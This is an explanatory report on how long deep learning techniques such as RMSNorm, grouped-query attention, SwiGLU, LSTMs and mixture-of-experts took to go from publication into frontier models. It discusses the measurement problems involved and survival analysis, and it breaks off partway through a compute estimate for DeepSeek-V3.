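# How long deep learning techniques take to get from publication into frontier AI systems

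## What is an adoption lag, and what is it made of?

An adoption lag is the time from a deep learning technique's first public description to its use in a frontier model, one that is among the most capable in the world at its release. Researchers constantly publish techniques meant to make training cheaper, faster or more stable, but most never reach a frontier model. Those that do can take anywhere from no measurable time to many years.

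Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, introduced grouped-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs while it writes an answer. Their paper appeared on 22 May 2023. In July Meta released Llama 2, and Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, reported that its larger versions used the technique, a gap of about eight weeks. RMSNorm took far longer. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it on 16 October 2019 as a cheaper form of normalization, the operation that keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. It cut running time by 7 to 64 percent in their experiments, at comparable performance. Meta's first LLaMA models, which Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, presented in February 2023, used RMSNorm forty months after that paper. (Both publication dates come from the appendix to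 Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a catalogue of 36 techniques in two leading open models.)

Both gaps need some qualification, and a few basic concepts have to come first.

### Networks, training and compute

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers, where the output of one layer is the input to the next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest LLaMA model has 80 layers and about 65 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes Gopher, a DeepMind model that also has 80 layers but has 280 billion parameters.

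During training a language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) over and over, and software measures how wrong the predictions are. For each parameter the software then computes a gradient: how much the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into new parameter values. In its simplest form the rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

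where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after step $t$, $g_t$ for their gradients, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Gopher's developers used an optimizer called Adam and LLaMA's used a variant, AdamW. Both work from running averages of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone.

Pretraining is the long first stage, which produces a base model from a very large body of text. For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, it covered 1.4 trillion tokens and took about 21 days on 2,048 chips. Post-training is everything developers do to the base model afterwards, such as fine-tuning it on example conversations or applying reinforcement learning from human ratings. Meta turned Llama 2 into the chat model Llama 2-Chat this way. The difference affects timing because a new kind of layer usually has to be in place before pretraining begins, while developers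 can try a new fine-tuning method on a base model they already have.

Compute is the amount of calculation, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed: operations per second.) A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token, so the LLaMA run needed about

$$6 \times 65\ \text{billion} \times 1.4\ \text{trillion} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

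Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original RMSNorm paper together took $1.37 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. Training the model that popularized the technique therefore took about 4,000 times as much compute.

Outsiders can learn more about open-weight models than about closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters and often a technical description, while the developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and may say little or nothing about the design.

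### Four dates

A technique has at least four dates that somebody might reasonably use to measure its progress:

- private invention, when someone first has the technique working;
- publication, when its first public description appears;
- first frontier use, the release date of the first frontier model known to contain it;
- default use, the point at which most new frontier models contain it.

The date of a private invention is rarely recorded. Ainslie and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Markus Rabe, had independently developed grouped-query attention and put a working version in public code. The Chinese company DeepSeek first described multi-head latent attention, another memory-saving design, in the May 2024 paper announcing its DeepSeek-V2 model. The lag measured from publication is therefore zero, even though DeepSeek must already have spent time inventing the technique,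 testing it and training a large model around it. Such cases are not rare. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 techniques that Barnett lists for the successor model, DeepSeek-V3, though he warns that companies tend to cite their own work more readily than other people's.

The date of first frontier use is also hard to establish. Gopher, a frontier model that used RMSNorm, came out in December 2021, fourteen months before LLaMA, and beat the previous best language models on about 81 percent of the tasks that allowed a comparison. Measuring to Gopher instead of LLaMA cuts the RMSNorm lag from 40 months to 26. The lag may be shorter still, since *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) lists T5, a Google model with a 2020 journal paper, among the language models that use RMSNorm. A release also comes well after the design decisions behind it. Gopher's training text dates from November 2020,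 over a year before its paper.

The eight-week figure for Llama 2 measures the time to first use in a leading open-weight model, not in a frontier system. Llama 2 was the best open model in its developers' comparisons, but it trailed the closed frontier, scoring 68.9 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 86.4 for OpenAI's GPT-4. Nobody outside the closed laboratories can say when a frontier system first used the technique. Even published papers can lack this kind of information. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), which counted how often the largest language models had adopted particular innovations, cautions that some papers leave it unclear whether a model used a given innovation.

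It also seems likely that Meta's engineers started work on grouped-query attention before the paper appeared, though the public record does not settle this. The Llama 2 model card gives the training period as January to July 2023, so training of the family had begun months before the paper came out. The 70-billion-parameter version took 1.72 million chip-hours, or 36 days of uninterrupted running on an assumed 2,000 chips. That would leave about three of the eight weeks for testing the technique, building it in and doing the post-training. The engineers may have started from Rabe's code or from multi-query attention, a more drastic version of the same idea that Google had already used in its PaLM model.

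There is also no exact date when a technique becomes the default, only dates by which it evidently had. In March 2025, *Transformers without Normalization* listed LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen, InternLM and DeepSeek as model families that use RMSNorm. In June 2026, *Beyond Perplexity* described both RMSNorm and grouped-query attention as "standard modernization choices" for a small research model trained on eight chips. These are mostly open models. Closed models plausibly followed the same pattern, but this is an inference.

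The choice of dates changes the answer a good deal:

| Technique | Counting from publication to | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Gopher, December 2021 | 26 months |
| RMSNorm | LLaMA, February 2023 | 40 months |
| RMSNorm | common use in open-weight families, by March 2025 | up to 65 months |
| Grouped-query attention | Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 months |
| Grouped-query attention | standard choice in research models, by June 2026 | up to 37 months |
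| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 0 months |

Individual rows in this table could be used to argue that good ideas spread almost at once or that they take half a decade. A lag means little unless the reader knows which kind of use marks its end.

### Four parts of the delay

Between publication and release, four different things can take up the time.

**Diffusion time** lasts until the people who could use a technique know of it and take it seriously. Learning of it may account for less of this time than coming to take it seriously. Touvron and colleagues named the models that inspired three of the first LLaMA's design changes: GPT-3 for where to put the normalization, PaLM for the activation function (a simple operation inside each layer), and GPT-Neo for the way of encoding word positions. The papers that introduced the last two techniques were two or three years old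 by then. The team seems to have taken each change seriously because another large model had already used it.

**Verification time** is the time needed to find out whether the technique helps at the scale and in the setting where it would be used. Before settling on grouped-query attention, the Llama 2 team trained 30-billion-parameter test models with three kinds of attention, each on 150 billion tokens. Smaller tests would have been quicker, but they can mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured the combined gain from a set of language-model innovations and found that, at very small scale, they reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 7.9. An earlier estimate for the whole field had put ten years of algorithmic progress at a factor of 22,000. The paper explains that an innovation's value can depend heavily on how much compute the model gets, so a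 technique that shows little benefit in a small experiment may help a great deal at larger scale. Some techniques avoid most of this delay. Barnett found that 9 of his 36 had needed negligible FLOP to develop, and most of those are more efficient ways to compute a mathematically identical result. Engineers still have to try them on a lot of hardware, but they don't need a long training run to learn whether the model gets worse.

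**Integration time** is the time a developer spends making the technique work with the software and hardware it already uses for training and for serving users. Meta chose grouped-query attention over multi-query attention for its largest Llama 2 models partly because it wanted to serve them on eight chips at once, and multi-query attention does not divide neatly among that many.

**Waiting time** runs from the moment a technique is ready until the release of the next model that can contain it. It includes the pretraining run and any later work before release. Meta trained a 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 with grouped-query attention but delayed its release because the company had not had time for enough red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output). Most architectural changes have to wait for a new pretraining run, but Ainslie and colleagues showed that developers can convert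 a finished model to grouped-query attention with about 5 percent of its original pretraining compute.

The adoption lag begins only once a technique has been invented, so none of its four parts includes the time it takes to have the idea. A laboratory that doubled its output of ideas would have more techniques to test and build in, but each could still take as long as before to reach a released model.

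The parts of an adoption lag add up to the whole only if they run one after another, and often they can overlap. For example, an engineering team can start writing the production version of a technique while the test runs are still going. This shortens the lag by the months of overlap if the tests succeed, but wastes the team's work if they fail, which is presumably why laboratories do not do it for every promising paper.

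### What more staff could and could not shorten

Suppose, for example, that a technique needs 2 months of diffusion, 4 of verification, 3 of integration and 9 of waiting, one after another. The lag is 18 months. Now suppose the laboratory doubles the number of people working on the technique.

An adoption lag depends on serial time, which adding workers does not reduce because one step must finish before the next begins. Pretraining is the clearest example. LLaMA's developers trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens at 4 million tokens per step, which took 350,000 steps, each starting from the parameters the previous step produced. More chips can make each step faster, up to a point, but more people cannot.

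In the example, let all of diffusion and integration be work that staff can divide among themselves. Of the 4 months of verification, let 1 be setting up and analysing experiments and 3 be test runs, each of which depends on the result of the one before. All 9 months of waiting are serial: 4 until the next pretraining run starts, 3 for the run, 2 for post-training and safety tests. (In reality extra staff could probably speed up those last 2 months a little.)

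| Part | Original staff | Work that staff can divide | Serial cost | Twice the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 2 months | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification | 4 months | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Integration | 3 months | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Waiting | 9 months | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 18 months | 6 | 12 | 15 |

With $n$ times the staff, the lag is $12 + 6/n$ months. Doubling the staff saves 3 months and ten times the staff brings the lag to 12.6 months, but no amount of hiring brings it below 12. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the work divides perfectly and that nobody has to spend time explaining it to new staff. The original team could also save 2 months without new staff by overlapping the stages, starting integration 2 months before verification ends.

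Both calculations hold the wait at 9 months, which would require the next model to be released sooner just because the technique was ready sooner. If the release date stays at month 18, a technique that is ready at month 6 instead of month 9 waits 12 months, and the lag is still 18 months. But if the extra speed allows the technique to be included in an earlier pretraining run, the saving could be much larger than 3 months.

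## How long are the lags when many techniques are counted together?

The 36 techniques that Barnett catalogued took a median of about a year and a half to get from publication to first use in a leading open-weight model from Meta or DeepSeek. Individual lags ranged from zero to almost eleven years. Leaving out six techniques that the two companies developed themselves raises the median to more than two years.

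### The lags, technique by technique

Barnett gives each technique's publication date and marks whether Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or both contained it. Many of the techniques had already been used in an earlier model from the same family, so each lag below ends at the earliest of these five models known to contain the technique: LLaMA (February 2023), Llama 2 (July 2023), DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024), Llama 3 (July 2024) and DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024).

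The developers' papers usually show which model used a technique first. Touvron and colleagues list the optimizer, tokenizer and layer types of the first LLaMA. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites the papers behind the methods Meta used to spread training over up to 16,000 chips. Meta released the largest Llama 3 model in July 2024 but smaller ones in April, so some lags that end at Llama 3 may be three months too long.

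The lags are in calendar months. Multi-token prediction, for example, appeared on 30 April 2024 and DeepSeek-V3, which used it, on 27 December 2024, a lag of 241 days, or 8 months. The table gives 16 of the 36 lags, and its last two columns give an earlier frontier model that contained the technique, where one is known.

| Technique | Published | First of the five models | Lag (months) | Earlier frontier model | Lag (months) |
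|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW (optimizer) | Nov 2017 | LLaMA | 63 | Chinchilla, Mar 2022 | 52 |
| SentencePiece (splits text into tokens) | Aug 2018 | LLaMA | 54 | Gopher, Dec 2021 | 40 |
| GPipe (puts different layers on different chips) | Nov 2018 | Llama 3 | 68 | Gopher, Dec 2021 | 37 |
| RMSNorm | Oct 2019 | LLaMA | 40 | Gopher, Dec 2021 | 26 |
| Line-level de-duplication of training text | Nov 2019 | LLaMA | 39 | – | – |
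| SwiGLU (activation function) | Feb 2020 | LLaMA | 36 | PaLM, Apr 2022 | 26 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word positions) | Feb 2021 | LLaMA | 24 | PaLM, Apr 2022 | 14 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (balance model size against data) | Mar 2022 | LLaMA | 11 | Chinchilla, Mar 2022 | 0 |
| FlashAttention (faster attention) | May 2022 | LLaMA | 9 | – | – |
| Breadth-first pipeline parallelism (reorders GPipe's work) | Nov 2022 | Llama 3 | 20 | – | – |
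| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Llama 2 | 2 | – | – |
| Context parallelism (splits long texts across chips) | Oct 2023 | Llama 3 | 9 | – | – |
| FP8-LM (training with 8-bit numbers) | Oct 2023 | DeepSeek-V3 | 14 | – | – |
| Multi-token prediction | Apr 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | – | – |
| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 0 | – | – |
| Auxiliary-loss-free load balancing (for mixture-of-experts) | Aug 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | – | – |

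The median of the 36 lags is 17.5 months, halfway between the middle two values of 15 and 20. The longest lag is 130 months, for warp specialization, a way of dividing work inside a graphics chip. It dates from 2014 and is a general programming method, not a deep learning technique. The second longest is 90 months, for byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens.

Including other companies' frontier models shortens seven of the lags in the table by 10 to 31 months. The effect is most obvious for the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, which the table leaves out. It appeared in June 2017, 68 months before LLaMA, but OpenAI's GPT-3 was already a Transformer in 2020. Lags to these five models are therefore best read as upper limits on the time to first frontier use.

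### Where one technique ends and the next begins

SwiGLU changes the part of each Transformer layer that processes tokens one at a time. In the original design, this part multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1)\,W_2$$

SwiGLU adds a third matrix, $V$:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}(xW_1) \odot xV\big)\,W_2, \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

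The symbol $\odot$ means that the two vectors are multiplied entry by entry, so one branch controls how much of the other gets through. For an input of width $d$, the original design has two matrices and an inner width of $4d$, which gives $2 \times d \times 4d = 8d^2$ parameters. To make up for the third matrix, Touvron and colleagues reduced LLaMA's inner width from $4d$ to $\tfrac{8}{3}d$, which keeps the total at $3 \times d \times \tfrac{8}{3}d = 8d^2$.

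SwiGLU takes a few lines of code and uses ordinary matrix multiplication, so integration can explain very little of the 26 months between the SwiGLU paper and PaLM. Most of that time presumably went on diffusion, verification and waiting for a suitable training run.

Rotary embeddings are about as simple. In attention, a model compares a "query" vector from one token with a "key" vector from another. Rotary embeddings turn each vector, two coordinates at a time, through an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$, with $R$ standing for the rotation,

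$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k$$

so the comparison depends on how far apart the tokens are and not on where they stand in the text. GPT-J, a small open model, used rotary embeddings in 2021, the year they appeared. It had 6 billion parameters and was nowhere near the frontier, so the lag in the table runs to PaLM instead.

The speed of rotation depends on a constant called the base frequency. A later paper showed that raising it helps models handle longer texts, and Llama 3's developers set it to 500,000. Barnett lists the higher base as a separate technique, published in September 2023, with a lag of 10 months. Someone else might reasonably consider it a setting of the 2021 technique and not count it.

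Multi-token prediction shows how much can turn on such decisions. It scores a model in pretraining not only on its guess at the next token but also on guesses at the tokens after that, so the quantity to minimise becomes

$$L = -\sum_t \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(x_{t+k} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where $n = 1$ gives back the ordinary case. In the original version the model makes its $n$ guesses in parallel. DeepSeek's engineers changed this so that each extra guess builds on the one before. Barnett gives the DeepSeek version a separate row, dated to the release of DeepSeek-V3 itself. The lag for multi-token prediction is 241 days if the two versions are one technique, and the second version has a lag of zero if they are not.

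### Why the newer techniques look faster

In the table, techniques published later have shorter lags. In the full list, the eight techniques from 2017 to 2019 all have lags of at least 39 months, while the 14 from 2023 and 2024 all have lags of 15 months or less. This pattern does not necessarily mean that adoption has sped up enormously.

However, most of this pattern comes from the choice of models, all five of which came out between February 2023 and December 2024. RMSNorm was published in October 2019, so 40 months is the shortest lag it could have on this list. Multi-token prediction was published in April 2024, so 8 months is the longest lag it could have. At least 12 of the 36 lags end at LLaMA, the earliest model, and they mostly measure how long before February 2023 each paper came out.

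The second half of this problem would remain even with a complete list of frontier models. A list of adopted techniques compiled in 2025 omits any technique from 2024 that takes four years to reach the frontier. It includes only the ones adopted quickly, which makes the lags for 2024 look short. A fair comparison of 2019 with 2024 would require following each year's techniques for the same length of time and including those not adopted by the end of that period.

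### Techniques that a laboratory develops for itself

Six rows in the catalogue are the adopting company's own work in the narrowest sense. Five are techniques that Barnett credits to DeepSeek, and the sixth is the set of scaling laws that Meta's researchers worked out for Llama 3. Their lags are 0, 0, 0, 4, 4 and 6 months. Excluding them raises the median lag from 17.5 months to 28.5 for the remaining 30 rows. Replacing seven of those 30 lags with the shorter ones in the last column of the table lowers the median to 26 months.

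The three techniques with zero lag, including multi-head latent attention, first appeared in the paper announcing the model that used them. DeepSeek published its mixture-of-experts design separately, in January 2024, four months before using it in DeepSeek-V2.

Inventing a technique in-house does not guarantee quick use, though. A November 2019 paper introduced line-level de-duplication, which removes repeated lines from web text. Three of its seven authors, Lachaux, Joulin and Grave, also co-wrote the LLaMA paper, where the method appeared 39 months later. Ten of the 21 people who wrote the paper introducing a higher base frequency for rotary embeddings had also worked on Llama 2, yet the change took up to ten months to reach Llama 3. In such cases the developer already knows about the technique, so most of the time probably goes to verification and waiting.

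### What secrecy does to the dates

The measured lag is too long if a closed model used the technique before any open model did, because outsiders don't know about the earlier use. It is too short if a laboratory held back its paper until after it had used the technique, because the lag is counted from the publication date.

In the second case the lag can be negative. Suppose a laboratory gets a technique working in January, releases a model with it in July and publishes the paper the following January. The adoption lag is minus six months, although the technique took six months to get from working code to a released model.

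Something like this may have happened with annealing, which means finishing a pretraining run on a mixture rich in high-quality data while the learning rate falls to zero. Barnett dates the relevant paper to 17 May 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes Meta's method as "akin to" the one in that paper, but the first Llama 3 models had come out in April. If Meta annealed those models in the same way, the lag is minus one month, and Meta was using the method before the paper came out. Two groups probably arrived at similar methods at about the same time.

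Undisclosed use of techniques is harder to correct for. *Who is leading in AI?* was meant to cover the ten largest language models as of June 2023, but it leaves out GPT-4, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 because too little was public about which techniques they contained. Of the models in 2023, GPT-4 best fits the definition of "frontier", since the study estimates that training it took $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about 36 times as much as the largest LLaMA.

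Relying on citations introduces a smaller bias. A catalogue built from references misses uses of a technique where the developer didn't cite its paper, and Barnett also counts papers that developers cite only as inspiration. Context parallelism is a borderline case because Meta's engineers cited the earlier work but built a different version. In their version, chips gather the data they need before computing, instead of passing it around a ring during the computation.

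### Other ways of counting adoption

*Who is leading in AI?* measures how widely techniques spread, not how quickly. It took innovations from a survey of language models, kept the 26 that companies had developed and that at least one of the ten models used, and checked each model's paper for each innovation. Google's 14 innovations were adopted 55 times in total, OpenAI's 5 were adopted 19 times, and Meta's 3 were adopted 13 times.

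Dividing these out gives averages of 3.9, 3.8 and 4.3 models per innovation. A typical innovation had entered only about four of the ten models, even though the study excluded innovations with no adoptions. First use evidently did not lead straight to default use. But the averages could not be anywhere near ten. Some innovations compete, such as the four ways of encoding word positions, of which a model normally needs only one. Others, such as the Chinchilla scaling laws, appeared after some of the ten models were finished.

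Another approach is to track what researchers in general work with. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) studied 39,116 language-processing papers from 2013 to 2022, using a language model to label the type of network from each relevant title and abstract. The share of recurrent networks, which process text one word after another, peaked at 43 percent in 2016 and fell to 7 percent by 2022. The Transformer's share rose from zero to 47 percent.

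As a check, two people labelled about 100 abstracts by hand. They agreed well on whether a paper relied on recurrence ($\kappa \approx 0.83$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but less well on which papers were relevant.

Five years after the Transformer paper, slightly under half of these papers used the design, while GPT-3 had used it within three. Researchers at large were slower than the frontier developers in this case. The share using recurrent networks peaked the year before the Transformer appeared, so some of its decline must have had other causes.

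In the same study, only about a quarter of the papers that had moved away from recurrence contained the word "transformer", so searching only for the new technique's name would have missed most of the change.

Citation counts are the easiest measure to collect but the furthest from actual use. In *Innovation adoption*, Zhai, Ding and Zhang (2021) treated every citation of seven well-known algorithms as an adoption. This makes sense for studying how ideas travel among scientists, but a paper can cite a method only to criticise it. The starting date can also be far off. For support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, they left out the first six years by counting from a 1998 tutorial instead of the original 1992 paper, because later researchers tended to cite the tutorial.

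### A rule of 12, 24 and 36 months

In *What Actually Works*, the blogger lambpetros proposes a rule for predicting lags, based on language models from 2023 to 2025. Under this rule, a technique that changes only the model's definition becomes standard practice in 12 to 18 months. One that needs a new kernel (a low-level program that carries out one operation on a chip) takes 24 to 30 months, and one that needs new serving infrastructure takes 36 to 48. It is plausible that techniques take longer to adopt when they are harder to integrate.

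The evidence is weak, however. Each of the three categories has only one main example (grouped-query attention, FlashAttention and mixture-of-experts). lambpetros chose the dates after the fact, and different choices would put lags outside the predicted ranges. FlashAttention's lag is 24 months if it became standard in May 2024, when several major new models relied on it. If the end point is instead January 2024, when a version of it entered PyTorch, the most common software library for training, the lag is 20 months, which is outside the predicted range. For mixture-of-experts, lambpetros counts from a January 2021 paper and gets 36 months, although the essay traces the idea to 2017.

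Techniques that weren't used to make the rule provide a better test of it. SwiGLU, RMSNorm and rotary embeddings change only the model's definition, so under the rule each should have become standard within 18 months. They took 26, 26 and 14 months just to first appear in a frontier model in the table, so SwiGLU and RMSNorm contradict the rule. RMSNorm is the less certain case because Google's T5 used a similar layer earlier. One could also object that both techniques predate the period the rule was meant for.

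The author says what would refute the rule, such as a kernel-level technique becoming standard in under a year. But "standard" has no threshold, so it would be hard to agree on whether this had happened. Setting a threshold in advance, such as use in more than half of the frontier models released in a given half-year, would make the rule testable.

### Counting techniques that nobody has adopted yet

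Most of the measures so far leave out techniques that have not reached the frontier, which makes lags look shorter than they are. Giving those techniques a made-up adoption date would also be wrong.

Statisticians have the same problem in medical trials, where some patients are still alive when the study ends. Their solution is survival analysis. Each technique enters the study when it is published, and the event of interest is first frontier use. A technique that is still unadopted at the end is "censored": its lag is unknown but longer than the time for which anyone has watched it. The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses both kinds of information. It gives the probability that a technique is still unadopted $t$ months after publication as

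$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $t_i$ are the lags at which adoptions occurred, $d_i$ is the number of techniques adopted at that lag, and $n_i$ is the number that were unadopted and still under observation just before it.

In a hypothetical study of ten techniques, frontier developers adopt four, after 6, 12, 24 and 40 months. The other six are still unadopted when the study ends, when two are 18 months old and four are 48 months old.

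| Months since publication | Still under observation | Adopted | Estimated share still unadopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 12 | 9 | 1 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 24 | 6 | 1 | 80% × 5/6 ≈ 67% |
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 67% × 4/5 ≈ 53% |

The two younger techniques count as unadopted for their first 18 months and then leave the calculation, so only six remain at month 24. The four adopted techniques have a median lag of 18 months. But the estimated share still unadopted never falls to half, so the median lag for all ten is more than 48 months, if it exists.

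A typical lag across all techniques may well not exist, because many techniques will never reach a frontier model. It would be better to estimate separately the chance that a technique is ever adopted and the time adoption takes if it happens. If a better rival ends a technique's chances of adoption, an analyst should record that as a different outcome from "not yet". When a technique first shows up in an open model, a closed model may already have used it, so the true lag lies somewhere between zero and the observed one. Survival methods can work with such a range instead of an exact date.

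Barnett's catalogue still can't be used for this estimate, because it contains only adopted techniques. The estimate would need a list of techniques chosen without regard to whether they were adopted, such as every change to the Transformer proposed at a particular conference in 2019. Somebody would then have to look for each one in every documented frontier model released since. This would be tedious, and developers probably tried and rejected many of the techniques without telling anyone. Even known rejections can be temporary. Meta's team considered mixture-of-experts for Llama 3 and rejected it to keep training stable, then used it in Llama 4 in April 2025.

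## Why did LSTMs and mixture-of-experts wait so long?

Long short-term memory (LSTM), a design for networks that read a sequence one step at a time, reached Google's voice search about 18 years after its 1997 paper. Mixture-of-experts, where each token passes through only a small part of a large model, reached a commercial frontier model whose developer confirmed using it 33 years after the original 1991 idea and seven years after the paper that gave it its modern form. Testing and engineering took some of this time, but more of it seems to have been spent waiting for data and hardware, and inventing parts that the first papers lacked.

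### What an LSTM does

A plain recurrent network carries a vector $h_t$ from step to step and updates it with each new input $x_t$:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$$

For a network to learn that an early sound affects a much later output, training has to send the gradient back through every step in between, and each step multiplies it by another factor. If that factor is 0.9, only about 0.003 percent of the gradient is left after 100 steps, and the network learns almost nothing from the early input. This is the vanishing-gradient problem. A factor of 1.1 is no better, because the gradient then grows almost 14,000-fold over the same 100 steps.

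Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the network a second vector, the memory cell $c_t$, which changes mainly by addition. In the form that later became standard:

$$\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) \\
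h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ each set the fraction of a signal that passes through. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much new material enters the cell, the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old content stays, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell's content reaches the rest of the network. When $f_t$ is 1 and $i_t$ is 0, the cell keeps its content for any number of steps, and the gradient along that path stays the same size.

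The 1997 LSTM had no forget gate, which is equivalent to fixing $f_t$ at 1. The cell's state could never be reset, so on a long unbroken stream of input its values could grow until they were useless. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added the forget gate in 2000.

### From the first paper to voice search

Speech had another problem that the memory cell did not solve. A recording usually comes with a transcript but no note of which instant belongs to which letter, and the usual way of training a network needed a label for every instant. Alex Graves and colleagues removed this requirement in 2006 with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). A network trained with CTC outputs a letter or a blank for each short slice of sound, and training raises the total probability of all the outputs that reduce to the right transcript:

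$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to y}\; \prod_t p(\pi_t \mid x)$$

Here $\pi$ is one slice-by-slice output. Merging its repeated letters and then deleting its blanks gives the transcript $y$. With three slices, five outputs give the transcript "ab": aab, abb, ab–, a–b and –ab, where – is a blank.

LSTMs trained with CTC won handwriting-recognition competitions in 2009, but speech took longer. In February 2014, Sak, Senior and Beaufays noted that speech researchers had so far used recurrent networks only on small phone-recognition tasks (identifying individual speech sounds). Among fairly small models, their LSTMs gave the best results yet on large-vocabulary speech (*Long Short-Term Memory Based Recurrent Neural Network Architectures*, 2014). In July 2015, a larger Google team combined LSTMs with CTC and found that feeding in several slices of sound at once, at a lower rate, made recognition faster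 and more accurate (Sak, Senior and colleagues, *Fast and Accurate Recurrent Neural Network Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition*, 2015). Google announced that September that voice search was using such networks, and a year later it introduced an LSTM translation system.

By then Google had far more data than anyone had in 1997. In *Large Scale Distributed Acoustic Modeling With Back-off N-grams*, Chelba, Xu and colleagues (2013) trained an acoustic model, the part of a recognizer that maps sound to speech units, on 87,000 hours of speech, or about ten years of continuous talking. The speech came from the logs of Voice Search, a product that did not exist in 1997. In *Neural Speech Recognizer*, Soltau, Liao and Sak (2016) used 125,000 hours to train an LSTM that output whole words from a vocabulary of about 100,000.

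Hardware and software had changed too. The steps of an LSTM have to run in order, so a graphics processor is only useful if it can work on many recordings at once, and spreading the training over several processors took further work. Li and Wu (2014) still devoted part of *Constructing Long Short-Term Memory based Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* to explaining how they did it. Libraries that compute gradients automatically became common only around 2010. Before that, anyone trying a new kind of cell had to derive and program its gradients by hand.

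Testing and engineering seem to account for little of the 18 years. Google went from its first large-vocabulary LSTM paper to the voice search announcement in 19 months. The team had presumably started before the paper, but even twice that time would be less than a fifth of the wait. The years up to 2006 included two inventions the final system relied on. Between 2006 and 2014, the main obstacles were probably a lack of data and cheap computation, along with some speech researchers' reluctance to take recurrent networks seriously. A shortage of data cannot explain the end of the wait, because Chelba and colleagues were already training a model without any neural network on those 87,000 hours a year before the LSTM paper.

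LSTMs stayed at the frontier only briefly. The Transformer paper appeared in June 2017, nine months after the translation system. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared small LSTMs and Transformers and found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. It extrapolated a gap of about 77 times at 2017 compute budgets. After the Transformer appeared, developers of large language models had little reason to choose an LSTM.

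### How mixture-of-experts works

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of a Transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, with $N$ parallel networks called experts. A small network called the router picks a few experts for each token, so the model uses only some of its parameters on that token.

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, give the standard form. The router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a matrix $W_r$ to get a list of scores $h = W_r x$, one per expert, and turns the scores into probabilities:

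$$p_i = \frac{\exp(h_i)}{\exp(h_1) + \dots + \exp(h_N)}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i\, E_i(x)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. Suppose there are four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With $k = 2$ only the first two experts run, and the layer outputs $0.64\,E_1(x) + 0.24\,E_2(x)$.

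Left alone, the router tends to settle on a few favourites. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, observed that the imbalance feeds itself, because the experts that get more tokens train faster and so get picked even more. The usual remedy is an extra term in the loss. In the version that Fedus and colleagues used,

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

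where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. With four experts and an even split the term equals 0.01. If every token goes to one expert with full confidence, it equals 0.04, so training pushes the router towards an even split.

DeepSeek-V3 shows what the arrangement buys. As *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports, the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, or 5.5 percent. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token, the run took

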